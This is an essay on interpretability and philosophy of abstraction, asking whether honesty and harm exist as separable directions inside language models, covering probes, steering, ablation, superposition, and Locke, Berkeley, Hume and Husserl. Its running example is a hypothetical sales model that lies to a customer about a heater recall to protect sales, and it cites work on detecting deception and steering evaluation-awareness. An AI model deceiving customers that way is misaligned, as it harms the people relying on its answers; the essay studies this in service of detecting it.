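# Separable Features or Aspects of Behaviour: How Neural Networks Represent Concepts such as Honesty and Harm

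## What it would mean for a concept to be separable inside a network

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People describe these models with words they usually apply to people, such as "honest" and "harmful". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, also look for honesty or harm in the numbers a network computes as it produces text. They sometimes report that they have found it and can strengthen or weaken it. To decide whether "honesty" can name something inside a network that one could find, read and change by itself, we need experiments, but we also need to know what would count as finding it.

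Suppose a shop uses a model as its sales assistant and has instructed it to protect sales of a certain heater. A customer asks whether the manufacturer has recalled the heater, and the model says no. When asked the same question without the shop's instructions, it correctly says yes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses pairs of prompts like these, one that puts the model under pressure and one that draws out its belief neutrally. Honesty then depends on whether the statement matches the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief matches the facts. The heater model is dishonest because it contradicted its own belief. A model that had never come across the recall would presumably be wrong both times, but it could still be honest.

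The two transcripts fit two accounts of the model's dishonesty. When the network wrote its answer to the customer, it may have been in an internal state that was absent in the plain setting and without which it would have disclosed the recall. Or "dishonest" may describe a disposition, meaning a pattern in how the model's answers vary across these two settings and many others, much as "punctual" describes a person's arrivals over a year and not a part of their body.

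Defining dishonesty does not settle what it would mean for the concept to be separable inside a network. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which concerns detecting knowing falsehoods from a model's internals, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. It therefore accepts substitutes for belief: what the transcript settles, what the model answers under neutral questioning, or what the model must have learned in order to do well on its training text. All of these lie outside the network's state at the moment it answers. Yet Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals presupposes a notion of deception on which internal states matter, not just outputs and their effect on users. The search for dishonesty inside a network therefore starts from labels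 based on the model's behaviour and history, but to succeed it must find something more than those labels.

### Activations and directions

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each layer uses this list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute a new list, which it adds to the one it received. The list at any layer is therefore the sum of the original numbers and everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, and in models of this size it has several thousand entries.

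An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in its list of numbers. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, written as a list of the same length. The dot product measures how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Researchers look at directions instead of single entries because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, and because nothing about how the running total works makes its individual entries special.

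Suppose researchers have collected a thousand activations from honest answers and a thousand from dishonest ones. They can train a classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in an activation, and it scores the activation by taking its dot product with those weights. A cruder method, which needs no training, is to average each group and subtract one average from the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both, and notes that when the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share.

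Probes leave the model alone. Steering changes it while it runs, by adding a multiple of some vector $v$ to the activation $h$,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

so that every later layer computes from the altered list. Ablation takes something away. In its most common form it deletes the component of the activation that lies along a direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

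Afterwards the dot product of the activation with $w$ is zero. Neither operation changes the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model behaves normally again once the researcher stops intervening.

### Vehicle and content

Even if the probe separates the heater answer from honest ones, it is not obvious what it has found. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state is about. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, shows that the word "feature" is used for both. In an influential paper on image classifiers, features are sometimes curve detectors inside the network and sometimes the whiskers and furry legs in the photograph.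 Headlines also mix the two, as in TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*, which is about signals that the company Anthropic found inside one of its models. Those signals are vehicles, and the claim that their content is "strategic manipulation" needs separate support.

In the heater case, the vehicle might be a direction at the fourteenth layer. Its content is harder to determine, because several things are true at once when the model misleads the customer. The sentence is false, the shop's instructions conflict with the facts, and the customer would like to hear that the heater is safe. A probe could succeed by reading a state that tracked any one of these. A model can also represent dishonesty without being dishonest. When it summarises a novel about a swindler, it presumably represents swindling in some detail, but the summary may be honest.

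According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann hold that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that suits what the state is supposed to be about. A similar condition seems right for honesty. A direction found by a probe may carry information about honesty, but it doesn't count as the model's honesty if later layers don't use it.

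### Three tests

"Separable" can therefore mean more than one thing, and it helps to break the claim into three tests.

A concept passes the read-out test if researchers can recover it from activations, including on new kinds of input. A probe trained on sales talk should also respond when a model hides a programming error from its user. High scores on familiar input are weak evidence, since the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the label. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, called a control task. Researchers give the same inputs random labels, train a second probe on those, and count only the margin by which the first probe outperforms the second.

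The next test is whether one can intervene to change the concept without changing unrelated behaviour, which has to be measured separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures how far steering shifts a model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which studies models that take images, compares the model's answers about unrelated concepts before and after steering. Developers already rely on such interventions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes audits of the model's behaviour under steering that inhibits its internal representations of being evaluated. These audits are informative only to the extent that the steering changes those representations and little else.

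A concept passes the uniqueness test if different methods and training runs identify the same unit. If two teams each find an "honesty direction" in one model, and the two directions are at right angles, both may have found something real, but neither can claim to have found the model's only representation of honesty.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. This definition includes the first two tests. They acknowledge that it omits the third, so a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off may be only one of several structures that would do so.

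Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, in which case a probe succeeds but steering does nothing. Steering along a vector may make the heater model more truthful by an unintended route, for example by making it too terse to offer unprompted claims, and an activation's position along that vector need not reveal whether an answer is honest. A concept that a network stores twice can pass the first two tests and fail on uniqueness. Every method may also find the same direction on every run, even though that direction tracks the length of the answer.

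### An example in two dimensions

Even when a network uses the concept in the simplest possible way, a method that can read the concept may fail to change it. This can happen even in two dimensions.

Let concept A lie along $a=(1,0)$ and concept B along $b=(0.6,0.8)$. Both arrows have length one, and they are not at right angles, since their dot product is 0.6. The network now stores two units of A and one of B:

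$$x = 2a + 1b = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

A probe that measures the amount of A in $x$ exactly, whatever the amount of B, must be orthogonal to $b$. The vector $p=(1,-0.75)$ meets this condition (its dot product with $b$ is $0.6-0.6=0$), and its dot product with $x$ is $2.6-0.6=2$, the correct amount of A. The dot product of $x$ with $a$ is 2.6, which is too high because $b$ points partly in the direction of $a$, so B adds 0.6.

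To remove A, we could ablate the direction $a$, which leaves $(0,\ 0.8)$. The probe $p$ then gives $-0.6$ instead of 0, because ablation removes the part of B that lies along $a$ as well as the two units of A. Ablating the probe's direction instead brings the reading of A to zero, but it leaves $(1.32,\ 1.76)$, which is 2.2 units of B where there had been one. Of the three methods, only subtracting $2a$ removes A and leaves B unchanged.

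| Operation on $x$ | Result | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| ablate $a$ | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| ablate $p$ | (1.32, 1.76) | 0 | 2.2 |
| subtract $2a$ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |

The operation in the last row, $x-(p\cdot x)\,a$, needs $p$ to measure A and $a$ to remove it. Similarly, in steering, adding $a$ raises A by one unit and leaves B unchanged, while adding $p$ raises A by about 1.56 and lowers B by about 0.94. So a vector that reads a concept perfectly can still be the wrong direction for removing it. If $a$ and $b$ were orthogonal, $p$ would equal $a$ and this problem would not arise.

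The vector $a$ depends only on concept A, but $p$ also depends on A's neighbours. If we add one unit of a third concept along $(0,1)$, the formerly perfect probe gives 1.25 instead of 2. A probe can therefore fail on new kinds of input even though nothing about A has changed. In two dimensions no other probe can fix this, because a vector orthogonal to both of the other concepts would have to be zero. Large networks have far more dimensions, but many researchers think they store even more features than dimensions, which they call superposition.

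The mean difference can also be wrong, because it recovers $a$ only if B is equally common in both groups of examples. If the examples with one unit of A also carry, on average, half a unit more of B, the subtraction yields $a+0.5b=(1.3,\ 0.4)$. The word "wrongly" is also justified only if the rest of the network reads A through $p$. A later layer that took the dot product with $a$ would get zero after the first ablation and 0.6 after the supposedly correct subtraction.

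### The same gap in real networks

Researchers have known for some time that the direction a probe learns can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) described how a trained probe tilts away from the direction of truth when some other feature is not orthogonal to it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "linear". One concerns the normal of the plane that divides true from false, which one needs for prediction. The other concerns the direction in which one must shift an activation to make the model treat a statement as having the opposite truth value. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a "filter" and uses "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves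 that for a concept with two values, the pattern coincides with the difference between the mean activations for each value.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in practice. They took three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families) and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each they built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

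where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ describes how widely the examples of one class scatter among themselves. When $\lambda$ is small the direction turns away from that scatter, as $p$ turns away from $b$. As $\lambda$ grows it approaches the plain mean difference. They scored every direction twice, once as a probe and once as a steering vector, and adjusted the strength of steering so that each direction disturbed neutral text by the same amount. The best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did, and this separation held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that they tried.

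That is strong evidence that reading a concept and changing it require different vectors, but much weaker evidence that there is a single best vector for changing it. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. This advantage varied with the layer and steering method, and it shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

Trained probes also do worse on uniqueness. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures the cosine between each of 150 probes and its corresponding pattern (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones). The median was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, so the probes' weights pointed in largely different directions from the patterns. When each probe was retrained on different portions of the data, the median cosine between its two least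 similar versions was 0.82 in the first model and 0.84 in the second, compared with 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference.

Stability within one model apparently does not guarantee that a direction will transfer well to another. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The mean difference kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand.

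Part of the gap may come from how researchers train probes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts a probe to the directions that most affect later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. In other cases the gap looks harder to close. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on clinical triage in which a model's activations distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly (a score of 98%, where chance is 50%), but four different interventions failed to turn that information into better decisions.

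### Three views

One can interpret results like these in three ways. The first is that honesty and harm are separable features, each with its own internal representation that better methods will isolate. The second is that they are aspects of what the whole system does, which a researcher can attend to separately but cannot find or change as separate parts. The third is that a concept is separable only relative to a method, a place in the network and a set of inputs, so the question of whether honesty is separable has no answer until someone specifies all three.

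## Abstraction in philosophy: separating in thought and separating in fact

Calling honesty an aspect of a model's behaviour means claiming that people can attend to it by itself even though it has no separate existence. John Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume disagreed about whether the mind can separate in thought things that never exist apart, an ability they called abstraction. Their disagreement was partly about psychology, but it also bears on whether being able to tell two features apart, such as a thing's colour and its shape, shows that they are two things.

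### Locke's general ideas

Everything that exists is a particular thing, yet most words are general. Nobody names every sheep in a flock or every crow that flies overhead, and such names would be useless in talking to people who had never seen those animals. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a word like "man" applies to many individuals because it stands for a general idea, and that we make general ideas by leaving details out of particular ones. A child starts with ideas of its nurse and its mother. Later it notices that many other people resemble them in shape and other qualities, and it forms an idea of what they all share. Locke insists that the child adds nothing new to form this idea, but only leaves out what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary or Jane and keeps what they have in common.

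Leaving the human shape out of the idea of a man gives the idea of an animal, which includes only a body, life, sense and the power to move itself. Leaving out sense and movement gives the idea of a living thing, and leaving out still more eventually gives the ideas of "being" and "thing". On this account, abstraction forms a new idea by removing parts of an existing one, so each more general idea is a part of the ideas it covers.

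It is harder to see what subtraction would leave of a triangle. The general idea has to cover triangles with and without a right angle, and triangles with three equal sides, two or none. In the chapter *Of Maxims*, Locke writes that it must be "all and none of these at once", and he calls it something imperfect that cannot exist. He is remarking in passing on how hard general ideas are to form, which supports his argument that children learn particular truths, such as that a stranger is not their mother, long before general principles. Berkeley nevertheless quoted the remark against him.

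### Berkeley on what we can think apart

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), George Berkeley begins by agreeing with his opponents that no quality exists by itself. A moving object, for example, has its colour, size and motion mixed together. But he denies their further claim that the mind can form an idea of colour without extension (the spread of a thing in space), or of a colour that is no particular colour.

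Berkeley accepts that we can separate some things in thought. He can imagine a man with two heads, and he can consider a hand or an eye apart from the rest of the body. Later in the book he adds the trunk of a body without its limbs and the smell of a rose without the rose. But any hand he imagines has some particular shape and colour, and he cannot imagine motion without a moving body, or motion that is neither fast nor slow. He holds that we can separate in thought only what could exist or be perceived separately.

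If there are no general ideas of Locke's kind, general knowledge needs another explanation. Berkeley describes a geometer who draws a black line an inch long to demonstrate how to cut a line in two. The line is particular, but the geometer uses it to represent all lines, so the demonstration holds for all of them. Ideas become general in the same way, through their relation to the things they stand for, while each idea remains particular in itself.

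Berkeley then considers an objection. Suppose someone proves, using a triangle with a right angle and two equal sides, that its angles add up to two right angles. How can that person know that the result holds for other triangles? Berkeley replies that the proof never uses the right angle or the equal sides, so the same steps would work for any triangle.

In the second edition (1734) he conceded that we can abstract to some extent. We can consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles or sides, just as we can consider Peter only as a man or only as an animal. He still denied that this gives us an idea of a triangle with no particular angles, since we can perceive things without considering them.

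Berkeley blames language for the belief in abstract ideas. People assume that every general name signifies one precise thing, and when no particular thing fits, they suppose that an abstract one must. The definition of "triangle" as a flat surface bounded by three straight lines doesn't pick out a single idea, because it leaves the size, colour and angles open. Berkeley thinks we need to keep a word to one definition, but that making it stand for the same idea everywhere is useless and impracticable. He adds that people can use and respond to words without having an idea in mind. People who do algebra don't think of the quantity behind each letter at every step, and a threat of danger can frighten someone who isn't thinking of any particular harm.

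### Can we think apart what cannot exist apart?

Locke could agree that colour never exists without extension and still keep his theory, because the theory is that the mind can separate in thought things that are never separate in fact. Berkeley therefore needs a premise to show that things inseparable in fact are also inseparable in thought, and scholars disagree about what that premise is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley*, Kenneth Winkler and Douglas Jesseph take his main argument to be that abstract ideas are impossible because they would be ideas of impossible objects. George Pappas, Martha Bolton and Margaret Atherton are among those who interpret the argument differently.

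The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley (1685—1753)* favours the argument from impossibility and relates it to the *Logic* of Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, which distinguishes three sorts of abstraction. The first is thinking of a part without the rest, such as a head without a torso. The second is thinking of a mode (a way that a thing is) without the thing, or of one mode without another. The third is thinking of a triangle as equilateral (having equal sides) without thinking of it as equiangular (having equal angles), though every triangle that is one is also the other. Berkeley accepts only the first. He rejects the others on a principle that many believers in abstraction also held, that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. It follows that we cannot conceive the impossible, and everyone agreed that a mode without a thing is impossible. In a draft of the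 Introduction, Berkeley called it a "receiv'd axiom" that nobody can conceive an impossibility.

Baxter (1997), in *Abstraction, Inseparability, and Identity*, doubts that this could refute Locke, because it isn't clear that Locke held the principle. It would be surprising if he had, since on his theory we conceive separately things that cannot exist separately. Baxter also thinks Locke could answer the objection about the triangle, which assumes that the idea of a triangle is itself a triangle and so must have sides of some definite proportion. Locke could reply that the triangle in his mind exists only as the object of a thought, much as a character exists only in a story. Its proportions could then be left unspecified, as a character's height can be, even though every real person has a definite height.

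Baxter therefore looks for a stronger argument, using Hume to fill the gaps in Berkeley. The resulting argument starts with a scalene triangle, which has no two equal sides.

1. The abstract idea formed from it is an idea of its triangularity but not of its scaleneness.
2. In that triangle, the triangularity and the scaleneness are inseparable.
3. Inseparable things are identical.
4. So the abstract idea is an idea of a certain quality and also not an idea of that quality, which is a contradiction.

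The third step looks false, since an isosceles triangle has triangularity without scaleneness. Baxter answers that, for Berkeley and Hume, no quality is literally present in two things, so the triangularity of one triangle is a different item from the triangularity of another. Bending a scalene triangle until two sides are equal isn't a counterexample either, because on their view a changed thing is strictly a new thing. They identify a triangle's triangularity with its scaleneness because they think only single things exist, and a triangle with two distinct qualities would be more than one thing. An earlier commentator, Julius Weinberg, suggested that the general quality is a part of the specific one. Baxter objects that one could then presumably destroy the other parts and leave the general quality behind, which is what Locke's view requires.

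The argument is valid, but Baxter acknowledges that its third step makes all the qualities of a simple individual identical with one another and with the individual itself. Readers who don't already believe this have little reason to accept that inseparable things are identical, and without that step the contradiction doesn't follow.

The simpler principle, that we cannot conceive the impossible, is doubtful too. Mathematicians reason about a largest prime number to prove that there isn't one, so in one sense they can conceive something impossible. If conceiving means forming a mental picture, the principle is more plausible, but then Locke can reply that general ideas are not pictures.

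The converse principle, that what we cannot conceive is impossible, is no more reliable. Berkeley's report that he cannot form an abstract idea of a man is evidence about his imagination, and perhaps about other people's. Baxter discusses the case of a blind person, who can obviously form an idea of extension without colour. Berkeley had allowed for this, since he claimed only that extension requires colour "or other sensible quality", and touch can supply one. The case still suggests that sighted people cannot picture a shape without a colour because of a limit on visual imagery, which is little evidence about shape itself. Whether we can think of two things separately is therefore weak evidence about whether they can exist separately.

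### Hume's globes and cube

David Hume thought Berkeley had made one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years, and he set out to confirm it in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He explicitly links difference in fact to separability in thought. Things are different if and only if they are distinguishable, and distinguishable if and only if they are separable in thought. The precise length of a line is not different from the line, so nobody can have an idea of a line without a precise length.

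Hume also adds a psychological mechanism to Berkeley's account of general words. When we notice that several objects resemble one another, we give them the same name. When we later hear the name, we think of one of them and are ready, by habit, to recall the others. Suppose someone hears "triangle", thinks of an equilateral one, and asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal. Other triangles at once come to mind and expose the mistake. The idea of one equilateral triangle can serve for "figure", "regular figure" and "triangle", because each word revives a different habit.

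This leaves Hume with a difficulty, because people do distinguish the shape of a body from its colour. His principle implies that we can separate shape and colour in thought if they are different, and that we can't tell them apart if they aren't. Medieval philosophers called this kind of distinction a "distinction of reason", but Hume thought hardly anyone understood the idea.

Hume's explanation starts with a person looking at a globe of white marble. The person receives a single impression, of white arranged in a certain form, and cannot separate the white from the form. The person then sees a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble. By comparing them with the white globe, the person finds two resemblances in something that had seemed to have no parts. The person can then consider the white globe's shape by thinking of the whole globe, colour included, while attending to its resemblance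 to the black globe, or consider its colour by attending to its resemblance to the white cube instead. Hume says that anyone who asks us to think of the figure without thinking of the colour "desires an impossibility".

In a note added later, Hume argues that things can resemble each other without having a common component. Blue is more like green than like scarlet, yet each is a simple idea, with no ingredient that blue and green share and scarlet lacks. He says the same of sounds, tastes and smells. If he is right, the white globe can resemble other objects in two ways without containing two things. The colours are a good example, although someone who thinks of blue as a mixture of hue, brightness and saturation may not accept that it is simple. Baxter also worries that Hume's explanation may succeed only by undermining the identity of inseparables, on which the objection to Locke relied.

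### Does attention amount to abstraction?

Berkeley concedes that we can consider a figure merely as triangular, which may seem to give Locke all he wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Ayers sees no real difference between Locke's abstract ideas and Berkeley's particular ideas "generally considered". Locke himself wrote, about the parts of space, that "a partial consideration is not separating", but Baxter thinks this passage concerns only separation in space. When Locke discusses abstraction, he writes of leaving some qualities out and retaining others, which sounds like more than paying attention to some of them.

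Baxter distinguishes two accounts of attention. On the first, a person attends to a triangle's triangularity and ignores its scaleneness. If those are the same quality, this is as contradictory as having an idea of one without the other. On the second, the person considers the triangle as triangular and not as scalene. This leaves out a way of considering the triangle, not necessarily one of its qualities, so it is no more contradictory than thinking of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star, which involves no contradiction.

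This kind of attention is enough for geometry, because a general proof about triangles only needs steps that don't depend on the particular angles. It therefore serves much of the purpose for which Locke wanted abstraction, but it doesn't support his claim that abstraction produces an idea containing only what all triangles have in common. "Aspect" is a suitable word for what such attention picks out, because we can attend to an aspect by itself, but it cannot exist or change apart from the thing that has it.

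### Husserl's pieces and moments

For Hume, the white globe's colour and shape are one thing that we compare in two ways. Edmund Husserl treats such features as parts of the object. In the third of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), he counts anything we can distinguish in a thing as a part of it. He divides parts into pieces, which could exist without the whole, and moments, which could not. A table's leg is a piece. *Part-whole* (2006), a chapter on this Investigation, gives a red patch and its aspects or "moments" as a typical example of what Husserl has in mind. The red is really in the patch but could not exist without it.

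A moment needs other parts to complete it, and *Husserl's Mereology and its Significance for Phenomenology* explains that a general law determines what kind of part can do so (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes). The red needs some extension, but not the exact extension it has. This makes Husserl's distinction more useful than a simple contrast between separable and inseparable things. If someone paints Hume's white globe black, its colour changes and its shape does not, although the colour never existed without a shape. The equal sides and equal angles of a triangle are more closely linked, because changing either changes the other.

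| Pair | Could the first exist without the second? | Could the first change while the second stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| a hand; the rest of the body | yes | yes |
| a globe's colour; its having a shape | no | yes |
| a triangle's equal sides; its equal angles | no | no |

A quality may therefore be able to change alone even if it cannot exist alone. Berkeley and Hume had little reason to dwell on this, because they were asking what ideas the mind can form. But it is important to anyone who wants to change one quality of a thing without changing the others.

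### Comparison and the evidence from probes

A probe trained on labelled activations resembles Hume's observer. Suppose an image network processes pictures of white and black globes and cubes. Researchers can get a probe for shape by labelling the activations by shape, or a probe for colour by labelling the same activations by colour, so the labels determine which resemblance the probe detects. This is only an analogy, since Hume was explaining how people distinguish qualities, but it shows why a successful probe doesn't establish that a network has a separable part for the concept. The difference that a probe for honesty detects might be due to a piece, a moment, or a resemblance with no common ingredient.

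The choice of examples also limits what a comparison can reveal. With only triangles, we could not tell whether a classifier had learned "equal sides" or "equal angles", because the two labels always agree. Adding non-square rhombuses, which have equal sides but unequal angles, and non-square rectangles, which have equal angles but unequal sides, would separate the two concepts. The same problem arises for honesty if the model's instructions conflict with the facts in every dishonest example, as they did in the heater case.

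The analogy fails in one respect, because Hume's observer ends up with a habit of comparing, whereas a linear probe gives researchers a vector they can use to intervene. In the two-dimensional example of an activation $x = 2a + b$, the term $2a$ is itself a possible activation, so it looks like a piece. The length and direction of $x$ are more like moments, because an arrow can't have a length without a direction, though one can stretch it without turning it. But one can write any vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, so appearing in one such sum doesn't make $2a$ a working part of the network unless later layers use it.

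A successful intervention would not prove that honesty is a piece either, since painting a globe changes its colour without making the colour a piece. Even if honesty is an aspect of a model's behaviour, an editor may still be able to change it without disturbing anything else. That would be possible if honesty is related to the model's other traits as the globe's colour is to its shape. If honesty is more like the triangle's equal angles, no improvement in method would make it possible.

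## The view that concepts are separable features

On the view that honesty is a separable feature, the network has a direction for honesty, later layers read it, and moving an activation along it changes how honest the model is and little else. This is a stronger claim than saying that someone could change honesty alone, as one can repaint a globe without reshaping it. The view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that this is a family of hypotheses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized one of them in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

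### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch use "concept" to mean anything about a model's output that can change while everything else stays the same. They define the concept male⇒female by pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because one combination would need a word that was both French and Russian.

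So far this concerns only words. The network comes in when the model chooses its next word. The model turns the context $x$ into a final activation $\lambda(x)$, has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary, and gives each word a probability

$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

Subtract the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", and do the same for other pairs of words that differ only in gender. If the resulting vectors all point the same way, gender has a direction $\gamma_W$ among the word vectors. Park and colleagues prove that this direction works as a probe. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" equal $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_W$ times a positive number that depends on the pair. A trained probe might confuse gender with language if the French texts it learned from were mostly about men. The direction $\gamma_W$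 avoids this because the words in each pair differ only in gender.

Contexts have directions too. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" lead to different odds for the gender of the next word and, ideally, to the same odds for everything else. If all such pairs of contexts differ along one direction $\lambda_W$, then adding $\lambda_W$ to an activation makes female words more likely and leaves every causally separable concept as it was. For a separable concept $Z$, such as language,

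$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W>0,\qquad \lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z=0.$$

The same rule applied to the two-dimensional example, where $a$ and $b$ were the vectors for changing A and B. The probe $p$ measured A correctly only because it was orthogonal to $b$.

The angle between two word directions, such as $\gamma_W$ and $\gamma_Z$, is less informative than it looks. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, each dot product between an activation and a word vector stays the same. The model therefore makes the same predictions, but the angles between the word vectors can change. Training depends only on the predictions, so it cannot favour one set of angles over another.

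Park and colleagues therefore look for a different inner product (a rule for calculating lengths and angles), under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, this "causal inner product" turns $\gamma_W$ and $\lambda_W$ into the same vector, so the gap between reading a concept and changing it disappears. To estimate it, they assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French tells us nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. They end up with

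$$\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\gamma_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_Z,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ describes how the vectors for the whole vocabulary scatter. The theory leaves one free number for each dimension, and they set all of these to one because they know of no principle for choosing them.

They tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the arrow between the words in each pair lined up with the average arrow for the other pairs much better than arrows between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most concepts' directions were nearly orthogonal, apart from those of related concepts such as different verb endings. The French⇒Spanish direction also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. When they steered the model along the gender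 direction after "Long live the", "queen" became more likely than "king" as the next word. In a similar test, steering along the gender direction did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The objection is reasonable, because even random directions in a large space are usually nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the near-orthogonality of language and gender is weak evidence that they are separable features. The effects of steering and the agreement between word pairs are better evidence, since random directions would produce neither.

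### Would honesty and helpfulness qualify?

The customer who asks about the recalled heater could get an answer that is honest and helpful ("yes, and here is how to return it"), honest and unhelpful ("I can't discuss recalls"), or dishonest and unhelpful ("no"). It is hard to think of a dishonest answer that would help this customer. But a model helping to plan a surprise party might tell the guest of honour that it knows of no plans, and many people would call that lie helpful. Whether honesty and helpfulness are causally separable therefore depends on the question and on whom the answer is supposed to help.

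A more basic problem is that Park and colleagues assume the output word alone reveals a concept's value. This works for "queen", which is female whoever writes it, but whether "no" is honest depends on what the model believes about the recall. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) similarly notes that truthfulness doesn't correspond to particular pairs of words.

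*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the formal theory to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tests it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. These concepts are still properties of words, and the original theory also leaves out the middle layers, where researchers usually look for honesty. The theory gives good reason to think that models can store simple properties of words separably. Honesty doesn't meet the theory's definition, so extending this conclusion to honesty requires assuming that models represent it in a similar way.

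### How a layer can store more features than it has dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably keeps track of far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get round this by using directions that are almost orthogonal, of which there can be vastly more. The cost is interference. If feature $j$ is present to degree $z_j$ and has direction $a_j$, a probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ gives

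$$\hat z_i=\sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j),$$

so every other active feature adds a small error to the reading.

These errors stay small if few features are active at once. Suppose the probe overlaps with every other feature by at most 0.01. With 20 of them active at strength one, the error is at most 0.2, but with 2,000 active it could reach 20 and make the reading useless. Language seems to suit this arrangement, because any one passage is about very few of the things texts can be about.

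In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that researchers have often treated as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each of those strengths to within a small error. Accessibility matters because a unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can use a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

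Suppose a network represents $m$ features, with at most $k$ active at once. If any decoding method were allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ would be enough. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough, and that the network needs at least a number proportional to $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$. Squaring the number of features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required, so a layer can store exponentially many features. Doubling the number of features active at once requires nearly four times as many dimensions.

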